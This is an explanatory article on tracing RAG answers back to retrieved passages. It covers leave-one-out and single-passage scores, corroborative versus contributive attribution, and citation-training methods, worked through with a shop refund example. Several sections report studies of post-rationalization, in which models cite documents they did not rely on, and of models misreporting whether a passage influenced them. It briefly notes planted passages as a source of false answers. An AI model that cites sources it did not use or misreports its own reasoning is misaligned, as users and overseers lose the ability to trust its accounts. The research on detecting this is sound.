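# Tracing a language model's answer to the retrieved passages that produced it

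## How a retrieved passage can lead to a false answer, and how its effect is measured

Context attribution is the task of tracing a language model's answer back to the parts of its input that produced it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the task in *ContextCite*, but most of the methods come from older work on which input features drove a classifier's prediction. Context attribution is mainly used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a document collection and gives a language model the passages it finds, along with the question. The model can then answer from material that wasn't in its training data, such as this week's news or a company's own files.

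Flaws in the collection can also carry over into the answer. Google's AI Overviews, which put a generated answer above the search results, once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a joke comment on Reddit that was in the model's input.

An attribution method gives each passage in the input an attribution score, a number for how much the passage contributed to the answer. Researchers disagree about what "contributed" should mean. Some delete the passage and observe the effect. Others average over many combinations of passages, fit a simple model to the results of many deletions, or use the model's attention weights or gradients. All of them aim at contributive attribution, which means finding the passages that caused the answer, whether or not those passages support it. Nearly all the methods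 rely on the same measurement, the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer when particular passages are in its input.

### From the question to the answer

In a survey of RAG security, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, divide the process into a retrieval stage and a generation stage. For retrieval, an encoder (a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, or vector) converts both the question $Q$ and each passage $D_i$ in the collection. A similarity function $\sigma$, often the cosine of the angle between two vectors, compares the question with each passage, and the system keeps the $K$ passages with the highest values:

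$$C = \operatorname{Top}_K \{\, \sigma(E(Q), E(D_i)) \,\}$$

This formula does not account for whether a passage is true. A shop's withdrawn refund policy resembles the question "How long do I have to return this?" about as closely as the current policy does, so the withdrawn policy may well rank higher.

Commercial systems add steps to this basic process. OpenAI's file-search tool for developers rewrites the question, runs a keyword search alongside the vector search, reorders the results, and passes at most 20 passages to the model by default. Experiments sometimes use more, as when Wang and colleagues retrieved 50 passages per question from collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million.

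In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the system sorts the retrieved passages, which form the context, by descending relevance and joins them with the question into a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). The language model then computes a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats. Each new token therefore depends on the question, all the passages and the answer so far, and the output does not show which passage mattered.

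A false answer can arise in several ways. A passage may be wrong because it is outdated, was written as a joke, or was planted. The model may misread a correct passage, a possibility that Cohen-Wang and colleagues stress. Two passages may lead to a false conclusion only in combination. An unrelated passage may displace something the model had learned correctly. In tests on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors rose by up to about 70% when models relied on a misleading context for facts they already knew. The error may also come from training rather than from any passage.

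### The probability of a fixed answer

Suppose the model has answered, and the answer $R$ consists of the tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_T$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

To compute the probability of a finished answer, one feeds the model the context and question, followed by the answer. At each position in the answer, the model produces probabilities for all possible next tokens. One takes the probability of the token the answer actually contains, instead of sampling a new one, and multiplies these probabilities together. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *TrustMargin* (2026), for example, keeps the prompt with its 20 retrieved passages fixed and appends a candidate answer word for word.

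A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes the probabilities for all positions of a known text in one forward pass (one run of the input through the network), whereas generating a text takes a step for every token. Scoring the old answer under a changed context therefore takes fairly little compute. Deleting each passage once requires one pass per passage plus one for the full context (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*). With long contexts and large models, the total compute is still substantial.

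When a change in the context makes an answer less likely, a single token can account for almost all of the drop. Suppose the answer is "Refunds are open for 90 days" and, for simplicity, each word is one token. If "90" has probability 0.91 and the other five tokens have a combined probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole answer is the product, about 0.90. If the change lowers the probability of "90" to 0.10 and leaves the rest alone, the product falls to about 0.10.

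Long answers have tiny probabilities, since every further token multiplies in another number below one. Most researchers therefore use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues go a step further and fit their model to the logit:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but a straight line fitted to them can give values below 0 or above 1. The logit maps probabilities onto all real numbers, so any value given by a line fitted to the logits corresponds to a possible probability.

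| | Probability | Log-probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likely | 0.9 | −0.105 | 2.197 |
| Answer unlikely | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 2.197 | 4.394 |

The measured effect of a passage depends on the scale used. Raising an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probability and 2.40 to the logit, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.99. On the logarithmic scale, the first rise counts for 2.30 and the second for less than 0.10, so a passage that turns a likely answer into a near-certain one has almost no measured effect. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues subtract probabilities, while Liu and colleagues subtract logarithms, so the same passage could score 0.8 by the first method and 2.2 by the second.

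Some researchers also divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. For the six-word answer above, this gives a typical probability per token of 0.98 before the change and 0.68 after it. When the answer stays the same, the division shrinks all log-probability differences by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking of the passages. The division matters in *TrustMargin*, which compares two candidate answers that may differ in length.

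### Why one scores the old answer

If the answer changes when a passage is deleted and the question is asked again, the deletion may not be the cause, because answers also change for other reasons. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. He used temperature 0, the setting at which the model always takes its most probable token, and still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in groups of varying size, and the group size changes the order of additions inside the network and therefore the rounding. After Horace He removed this dependence on group size, all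 1,000 texts were identical.

If someone deletes a passage and the wording of the reply changes, they can't tell from that reply alone whether the deletion or the server load caused the change. Rounding that varies with server load can change which of two tokens the model picks, but it normally shifts a computed probability only a little. A probability also reveals smaller effects of a deletion than the reply does. If deleting a passage lowers the false answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, that answer is still the most probable one, so the model will most likely repeat it, and the passage will appear to have had no effect to someone who compares only the replies.

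This measure uses the probability of an exact string of tokens, which can drop merely because the model now prefers "three months" to "90 days". Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, object to likelihood measures on related grounds and judge a passage by whether it helps the model answer correctly. A drop in probability also doesn't show what the model would answer instead, and the new answer could be just as false. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) therefore reports both the drop in the old answer's average log-probability and how close the old answer is in meaning to a newly generated one. When a commercial model doesn't provide probabilities, researchers can compare the answers' text instead.

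### How large a passage should be

A passage is the unit of text that receives a score, and whoever runs the analysis chooses its size. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly score sentences. Wang and colleagues split long documents into 100-word pieces, and Trinh and colleagues split theirs into 500-token pieces that overlap by 50 tokens. OpenAI's default is 800-token pieces that overlap by 400.

Smaller passages locate the error more exactly, but there are more of them, and they depend on one another. In the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the average context ran from 32 sentences for news articles to 166 for Wikipedia articles, with a maximum of 872. They illustrate the dependence with three sentences, "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John, so the deletion removes one fact but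 in effect creates another. Single words depend on one another even more, and in a trial, scores for words predicted the effect of deletions less well than scores for sentences did.

Liu and colleagues found that on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several documents, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of deleting its sentences one by one. This is encouraging for large passages, because one can start with paragraphs and then examine sentences only in those that matter. However, the correlation describes only that dataset, and there is no reason to expect the sum to match the paragraph's effect when two sentences repeat each other.

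Overlap between passages produces this kind of repetition. When a long document is split into 800-token passages with an overlap of 400 tokens, almost every sentence appears in two neighbouring passages. If the search returns both, the model receives the same outdated sentence twice, and deleting either passage leaves the other copy in place.

### One statement in a longer answer

Real answers often run to several sentences of which one is false. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a statement as any unbroken run of tokens $r_i, \ldots, r_j$ within the answer and use the probability of that run, given everything the model had written before it:

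$$p(r_i, \ldots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

The computation is the same as before, except that the multiplication begins at token $i$ and stops at token $j$. One forward pass gives the probabilities of all tokens, so we can use the same set of deletions to score every statement in the answer, and scoring another sentence takes very little extra computation.

Conditioning on the earlier text can hide a passage's influence on later sentences. Suppose the assistant writes, "Refunds are open for 90 days. You can return the lamp you bought on 1 March until 30 May." The date in the second sentence follows from the first sentence, which stays in the input while the second is scored. The date therefore remains probable whatever is deleted from the context, and no passage receives a high score for it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method. The practical solution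 is to score the sentence where the false claim first appears.

### The refund example

The methods can be compared on equal terms using an invented case. A shop's RAG assistant tells a customer that refunds are available for 90 days, when the true limit is 30 days. $v(S)$ is the probability of this false answer when the context is the set of passages $S$. It equals 0.9 if $S$ meets a given condition and 0.1 otherwise, and there are three versions of the condition.

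| | What lies behind the false answer | $v(S) = 0.9$ | $v(S) = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $m$ passages each state the old 90-day rule | $S$ contains at least one of them | $S$ contains none |
| Case 2 | One passage reads "the standard window is 45 days", another "members get double" | $S$ contains both | $S$ lacks one or both |
| Case 3 | The model holds the 90-day rule from training | always, even if $S$ is empty | never |

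All other passages have no effect in any of the cases.

Wang and colleagues describe the first two patterns in terms from cooperative game theory. They call an output an "existence game" if any one of a set of texts is enough to produce it, and a "unanimity game" if the model needs all of them. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for sharing credit among the sources of a generated search result, treats the same patterns as competition between overlapping sources and cooperation between complementary ones. Retrieved text commonly contains both. Trinh and colleagues study case 3, in which a passage may state exactly what the answer states and still receive a score near zero because the model would have given the same answer without it.

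The example is simpler than a real system. Its "other passages" include the current policy page with the 30-day limit, if the search finds it, and in practice that page would presumably lower the false answer's probability. The assumption that most passages have no effect is more realistic. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two, and for news summaries and question answering they found few such sentences, even in long contexts. But they deleted one sentence at a time, so their count could miss sentences that repeat each other.

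Case 3 is the most simplified case. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* found that models drew on the context 87.1% of the time when they could answer a question from either their training or the context. A real assistant that had learned the 90-day rule might therefore still take it from an old policy page whenever the search supplied one. The assistant in the example never does, and the probability stays at 0.9 with or without the page.

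## Passages that support an answer and passages that caused it

A passage can cause an answer without supporting it, and it can support an answer that it did not cause. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, gave the two relations their names. They take a model's output $y$ to a question $x$, pick out the stretch from token $i$ to token $j$, and call the result $z = (x, y, i, j)$. A function then scores how far a source $s$ accounts for $z$. For corroborative attribution, the function compares only what the two texts say:

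$$\operatorname{corr}(z, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ corroborates } z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

"Corroborates" can mean that the source contains the same words, that the statement paraphrases part of the source, or that the statement follows logically from it. None of these depends on which model wrote the answer, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model.

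For contributive attribution, the score depends on a particular model $M$:

$$\operatorname{cont}_M(z, s) \in [0, 1]$$

Contributive attribution measures how important a document $s$ was to the output of a model $M$. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training documents, so they compare $M$ with a copy trained without $s$. One way is to compare the two models' loss on the original answer, which for a language model is the answer's negative log-probability. Another is to compare meanings, and count $s$ as contributing if the copy's answer no longer corroborates the original. Suppose $M$ gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Then $s$ contributed if the copy answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it answers "3,475,000 metres", which is the same length.

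Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the distinction to passages in a model's context. They compare the same model with and without a passage in its input, which requires no retraining.

A passage can cause an answer without supporting it, as another variant of the refund example shows. Suppose the shop's current policy page reads "Refunds are open for 30 days, exchanges for 90 days". The assistant confuses the two periods and tells the customer that refunds are open for 90 days. This false answer has probability 0.9 when the page is in the context and 0.1 when it is not.

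| Passage in the context | Supports "refunds are open for 90 days" | Caused the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The only copy of the old policy, which the model followed | Yes | Yes |
| The current policy, which the model misread | No | Yes |
| The old policy, when the model held the 90-day rule from training | Yes | No |
| A page on delivery times | No | No |

The literature uses "context attribution" for both tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave that name to contributive attribution, but Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, define it as finding the sentences that fully support an answer, which is corroborative attribution.

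### Similarity and entailment

The way to look for support that takes the least compute is to reuse the vector comparison behind retrieval. The method compares each sentence of the context with the question and answer together, and returns every sentence whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Radevski and colleagues tested this with E5, an encoder with 561 million parameters, on datasets in which annotators had marked the supporting sentences. On SQuAD, E5 found 76.5% of the supporting sentences (its recall), but only 38.1% of the sentences it returned were supporting ones (its precision). On HotpotQA, recall was 41.4% and precision was 12.4%. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 50.9 on SQuAD and 19.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 17.3 and 7.3 for random selection.

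HotpotQA is harder because some of the supporting sentences barely resemble the question. Radevski and colleagues use the example of a question about where Michael Jordan's former team is based. One of the sentences needed to answer it is about him winning six championships with the Chicago Bulls, and doesn't include the team's location.

For the misread policy page, similarity would probably return the right passage, since the page and the answer share "refunds", "open" and "90 days". But a page reading only "Refunds are open for 30 days" would also score high, although it contradicts the answer and did not cause it. The retriever has already selected passages by their similarity to the question, so most of them are on the same subject.

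An entailment check uses a second model to decide whether a passage implies the statement, a task called natural language inference. A general language model can do this from instructions alone. In tests by Radevski and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached an F1 of 95.5 on SQuAD but only 52.5 on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, it rarely chose a wrong sentence but missed more than 60% of the right ones. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 96.1 and 78.2 after training on about a million synthetic examples. The researchers made these examples by giving the larger model a few Wikipedia sentences and having it write a question and answer that those sentences support, so they knew the supporting sentences from the start.

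A perfect entailment check would return nothing for the misread page, because "exchanges for 90 days" implies nothing about refunds. The shop would learn that nothing in the context supports the answer, but not where the 90 days came from. A check that takes passages one at a time would also find no support in case 2. Neither "the standard window is 45 days" nor "members get double" implies a 90-day window on its own, although together they imply one for members.

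### Citations that the model writes

Many RAG systems have the model add a marker such as "[2]" after each sentence. A model that misread the policy page may well cite it, because the same misreading can produce both the sentence and the citation. A customer who opened the page would then see the mistake. But the marker is also generated text, so nothing guarantees that it points to the page the model misread. The model could equally cite another page that mentions refunds.

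Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties of such citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from knowledge stored in its weights and then finds a document that agrees. By their definition, a citation of the misread policy page is neither correct nor faithful, even though it identifies the passage that caused the answer. Only the causal half of the definition of faithfulness matters when investigating a false answer.

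Most evaluations of citations measure only correctness. For example, *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model whose citation markers carry an average of the cited document's token vectors, and reports citations 5.8% better on average than those of the best earlier method. An entailment model scores the citations, so a model that produced the answer from its training and then attached a fitting document would score just as well. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately tests whether the cited titles match the expected ones and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

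Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model had used the documents it cited. They reasoned that a faithful citation should stay where it is when someone adds irrelevant material. They gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with five Wikipedia passages each. They then copied a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and ran the question again. The new answer repeated the phrase in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

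Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In their main test, they copied four words of a sentence in the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. They also added a control, running the question without the copied words to see how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. In the main test the control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input and the model, which always takes its most probable token, gives the same answer. The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. When any citation of such a passage was counted, the rate was 79–90% with the copied words and 100% without them, so the copying had, if anything, reduced it.

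| Dataset | Sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

On Natural Questions, Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0% is far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for comparable passages. Part of the gap arises because Khan and Bhuyan include answers that no longer contain the phrase. The citation format may explain more of it. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the one cited before. When counted the same way, the results for random documents are close, at 9% (116 of all 1,344 questions) for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen.

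Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based datasets is unfaithful. Their test supports the weaker claim that, on two of the three datasets, about that share of citations moves to another passage when wording is copied into it. The passage cited at first may still have caused the answer. They also concede that the altered passage does contain the copied words, so a model told to answer from the passages could legitimately cite it. They did not check by hand how often this happened.

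Three search agents were trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. On the same test, none did detectably better than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

Changing the facts in the passages tests use more directly. *Cited but Unused* (2026) takes a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and generates a new answer. If the model gives the new value, it used the context, and if it gives the old one, it relied on knowledge stored in its weights. The paper discards cases where the model gives both values or neither. In the refund example, this means changing every "90" to "60". A model that had misread the policy page would then presumably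 answer "60 days", so this test would detect use where an entailment check finds no support. But because the edit covers all the passages at once, the test distinguishes context from training but doesn't show which passage mattered.

Models' reports of whether they used a passage are also unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compared what a model reported about a passage's influence with whether its answer differed when the passage was absent. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice benchmark, the model reported that the passage had influenced its answer in 98% of cases where it had and 65% of cases where it had not. If the passage had been influential in half of the cases, only 60% of these reports would be right. After training on such comparisons, the model reported influence in 86–92% of cases where the passage had been influential and 21–38% of cases where it had not. Each case was labeled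 as influential or not from a single comparison answer, so some labels may be wrong.

In *Towards Transparent RAG*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model to list the useful references first, then reason, then answer, and claim that this reduces post-rationalization. This order prevents the model from choosing references to fit an answer it has already written out. But a model that knows the answer from training can still list passages that agree with it, and a reward for relevant references would not discourage this. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model can write identical text whether it used a document or its memory. The researchers therefore use activation patching, which replaces internal values from one run with those from another, to find the components of the network that influence citing.

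### SelfCite: citations trained on deletions

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the model's own probabilities to reward citations that point to text it relied on. Let $r$ be a statement in the answer, $C$ the context and $E$ the sentences that the model cites for $r$. They measure how much the log-probability of $r$ drops when they delete the cited sentences, and how well it holds when they delete everything else:

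$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in the input throughout. In the sum, the terms with the full context cancel:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

In the refund example, the reward takes only three values.

| What the model cites for "90 days" | $p(r \mid E)$ | $p(r \mid C \setminus E)$ | Reward |
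|---|---|---|---|
| The misread policy page | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| Case 1, one of two copies of the old rule | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1, both copies | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| Case 2, one of the two passages that combine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2, both passages | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| Case 3, any passage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cases 1 and 2, an unrelated passage | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.20 |

Citing the misread page earns the full reward, although an entailment check would reject it. The reward is also higher for complete citations when passages repeat or complete each other, but it has no built-in penalty for citing too much. In cases 1 and 2, citing the entire context also earns 2.20.

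Chuang and colleagues had to limit length separately for this reason. They use best-of-N sampling, in which they sample ten citations for each statement, discard those over 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence, and keep the one with the highest reward. To avoid this sampling for every answer, they also train the model with SimPO, a preference-learning method, on pairs that contain the same statements with the original and the improved citations. The improved citations tended to be longer, so they padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences. Without the padding, the trained model cited far too much, and its F1 on HotpotQA was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

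They started from LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite sentences, and tested on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of five datasets with long documents.

| Method | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| With best-of-N sampling | 77.5 |
| With SimPO training | 77.9 |
| With both | 79.1 |
| ContextCite, 32 deletions | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 deletions | 68.9 |

The training barely changed the correctness of the answers, at 69.8 against 69.6. The method also works without annotated citations. A Llama model trained on citations that ContextCite produced rose from 65.7 to 71.5.

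SelfCite trains a model to cite the text that caused its statement, but on this benchmark GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports the statement. The score still rose, which suggests that the sentences a model relies on mostly support what it writes, at least on these datasets. The rise does not show how SelfCite performs on false answers, and citing the misread policy page would lower its score. ContextCite's lower score is not evidence that it finds causes less well, because the benchmark measures support and because ContextCite ran on a different model, one without LongCite's citation training.

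### When support is enough

A reader can check the result of support-finding by opening the passage, whereas checking a causal score means running the model again. Support-finding needs only the question, the answer and the passages, so it works on closed commercial models that provide no probabilities. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it is also fast enough to run while the user waits.

Radevski and colleagues had 12 people judge whether answers were correct, with supporting sentences highlighted or with no highlights. With highlights from their trained model, people took 148.6 seconds per answer and were right 86.4% of the time, compared with 171.8 seconds and 84.1% without highlights. Highlights from the untrained 1-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy to 77.3%. With so few people, the difference between 86.4% and 84.1% could easily be due to chance.

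Someone investigating a false answer already knows it is wrong and wants to know what to change. Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborating sources do little to explain why a model produced an output, so they offer limited help in correcting it. If several copies of the old policy caused the false answer, an entailment check works well because it returns all of them, and the shop can delete them. If the model learned the 90-day rule in training, the check still returns the old policy page, but the assistant keeps giving the false answer after the shop deletes it. If the model misread the current policy, the check returns nothing, and the shop doesn't learn that rewording one sentence might solve the problem.

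The two kinds of attribution can also be used together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement is less likely to be accurate when the sources that caused it do not support it. The misread policy page is such a case, and recognising it requires both a causal score and an entailment check.

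## Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest causal score comes from deleting one passage and computing the probability of the original answer again. The leave-one-out score of a passage $s_i$ is the resulting fall in probability. With $C$ for the full context and $v(S)$ for the answer's probability when the context is $S$, as in the refund example, the formula is

$$\text{LOO}(s_i) = v(C) - v(C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

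This resembles the but-for test that courts use to establish causation. Speeding caused a collision if the collision would not have happened but for the speeding. A passage contributed to a false answer if the answer would have been less likely without the passage. Unlike a court's yes-or-no decision, the score is a matter of degree.

The score can also be negative. If deleting the current policy page, with its 30-day limit, raised the false answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the page would score −0.05.

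One can also delete everything except one passage. The single-passage score is the answer's probability when $s_i$ is the whole context, $v(\{s_i\})$. Wang and colleagues call it "single text contribution". It is a probability rather than a difference, so it means little until one compares it with $v(\varnothing)$, the probability of the same answer with no context.

### Necessity and sufficiency

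A passage is necessary for an answer if the answer becomes unlikely without it. It is sufficient if it makes the answer likely on its own. Leave-one-out scores measure necessity, and single-passage scores measure sufficiency. The two often disagree in the refund example.

| Passage | Leave-one-out score | Single-passage score | Probability with no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, the only copy of the old rule | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
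| Case 1, each of two or more copies | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Case 2, each of the two passages that combine | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Case 3, any passage | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cases 1 and 2, an unrelated passage | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When two passages state the old 90-day rule, deleting either one leaves the answer's probability at 0.9 because the other still states the rule. Both copies therefore score 0, the same as a page on delivery times. Someone relying on leave-one-out would conclude that no passage caused the answer, although deleting both copies would lower its probability to 0.1. The single-passage score correctly identifies each copy.

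In case 2, the model gives the false answer only when the context contains both "the standard window is 45 days" and "members get double". Deleting either passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0.8. With either passage alone, the probability is 0.1, no higher than with an empty context. The single-passage score therefore fails when passages produce an answer only in combination. Leave-one-out detects these passages, but it fails when passages repeat each other.

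Wang and colleagues give an example of each failure. In the first, a planted text and a genuine announcement give the same release date for a television season. Deleting either one may barely change the probability of that date, because the other still gives it. In the second, one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. A model can work out from the two together that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither text alone makes that answer likely.

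Even when leave-one-out finds the right passages, its scores don't divide their combined effect between them. In case 2, the two scores add up to 1.6, but deleting both passages lowers the probability by only 0.8. This doesn't matter if the shop only wants to stop the false answer, since removing either passage is enough.

In case 3, leave-one-out correctly gives every passage a score of 0. The single-passage score is 0.9 for every passage, including the page on delivery times. We can see that none of them matters only by comparing that score with the score for the empty context.

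Computing both scores does not solve the problem when a context contains both patterns. Suppose two passages each state the 45-day window and a third says that members get double. Deleting one of the 45-day passages changes nothing, and neither produces the answer alone. Each therefore has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a single-passage score of 0.1, the same as an unrelated page. Only the passage about members has a higher leave-one-out score, 0.8.

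Trinh and colleagues apply the two ideas to groups of passages. They take the $k$ passages that an attribution method ranks highest and measure a model's accuracy $A$ on a set of questions with four different contexts:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A(\text{top } k \text{ only}) - A(\text{no context})}{A(\text{full context}) - A(\text{no context})}$$

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{A(\text{full context}) - A(\text{all but top } k)}{A(\text{full context}) - A(\text{no context})}$$

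They combine sufficiency and necessity in a geometric mean, which is 0 if either one is 0. The same formulas can be applied to the refund example by using the false answer's probability in place of accuracy. With two copies of the old rule and $k = 1$, sufficiency is 1 and necessity is 0. In case 2, sufficiency is 0 and necessity is 1. With $k = 2$ and the right two passages, both values are 1 in both cases. In case 3, the formulas are undefined because the full context doesn't change the false answer's probability, so the denominator is 0.

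Testing the right group of passages would solve both problems, but the analyst doesn't know in advance which passages belong to it. Twenty passages form 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so other methods sample combinations and average each passage's effect over them.

A simpler precaution, which Liu and colleagues strongly recommend, is to remove duplicates before computing leave-one-out scores. If the analyst keeps one of two identical copies of the old policy, its score rises from 0 to 0.8. The shop must still delete both copies from its collection. Identical copies are easy to find, but two pages can also state the same rule in different words. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which compares leave-one-out with an averaging method, notes that real RAG systems do not reliably filter out such repetition.

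### What else a deletion changes

A deletion can also change the meaning of the text that remains. In the San Francisco example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, "he" refers to Charlie, but it refers to John once "Charlie lives in New York" is deleted. If the model had answered that Charlie visits San Francisco, this deletion would make the answer less likely, so the New York sentence would probably receive a high score. That score is correct as a but-for judgement, because the model needed the sentence to link "he" to Charlie. However, the sentence doesn't mention San Francisco, so a reader who looks it up may not understand the score.

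If the model had instead wrongly answered that John visits San Francisco, deleting the New York sentence would make that answer more likely, so the sentence would get a negative score. Deleting whole documents avoids most of these problems because a pronoun and the name it refers to usually disappear together.

In most of their experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues join the remaining sentences into one text, with no sign of a gap. For HotpotQA, whose documents have titles, they keep a title as long as at least one sentence of its document remains. The model can use the title to work out what a sentence beginning with "he" or "it" is about. But the researchers never score the title separately, and if a document has only one sentence, that sentence's score includes the effect of the title.

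Deleting a passage also moves the passages after it. Removing the third of 20 passages moves the last 17 forward, and if the prompt numbers its passages, the numbers either skip from 2 to 4 or shift by one. Models can use the same passage differently depending on its position, so part of a leave-one-out score may come from these shifts in position.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that the deleted text could be replaced with a placeholder, though they did not use one. A placeholder such as "passage removed" would preserve the numbering and show that something is missing. But the later text still moves unless the placeholder is as long as the passage it replaces. The placeholder itself may also change the model's answer, for example by leading it to reply that it lacks the necessary information. If plain deletion and a placeholder give a passage about the same score, the removal method probably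 makes little difference.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, remove text inside the network instead. In a transformer's attention layers, each token $t$ takes in information from itself and the tokens before it, as a weighted average of vectors $u_j$. The method multiplies each weight by a factor $\chi_j$:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j \, e^{a_{tj}} \, u_j}{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j \, e^{a_{tj}}}$$

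Here $a_{tj}$ determines how strongly token $t$ draws on token $j$. A factor of 1 leaves token $j$ as it was, and a factor of 0 removes it from both sums. Setting the factor to 0 for every token of a passage, in every layer, has the same effect on the answer as deleting the passage, except that all other tokens keep their original positions. This still does not repair broken references, so "He" would still appear to mean John.

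Computing the single-passage score changes the input far more than leave-one-out does. A model that normally receives 20 passages receives only one, perhaps a single sentence without its surroundings. If the prompt restricts the model to answering from the documents, it may be more likely to reply that they don't contain the answer. A passage can therefore get a low single-passage score because it is hard to interpret alone, even if it supplied the decisive fact in the full context.

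### The cost, and how AttriBoT reduces it

Liu and colleagues estimate the cost of leave-one-out's repeated forward passes by counting about two arithmetic operations per model parameter for every token in the input. For $n$ passages of $T$ tokens each and a model with $P$ parameters, the deletions take about

$$2PT \, n(n-1)$$

operations, because each of the $n$ passes covers $n - 1$ passages. The estimate ignores the question and the answer, which are usually short compared with the context. Doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the cost. With 20 passages, the model processes 380 passages in total, and with 40 it processes 1,560. Single-passage scores take much less compute. Each pass covers only one passage, so all the passes together process about as much text as a single pass over the full context.

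Liu and colleagues' AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores using four shortcuts, separately or in combination.

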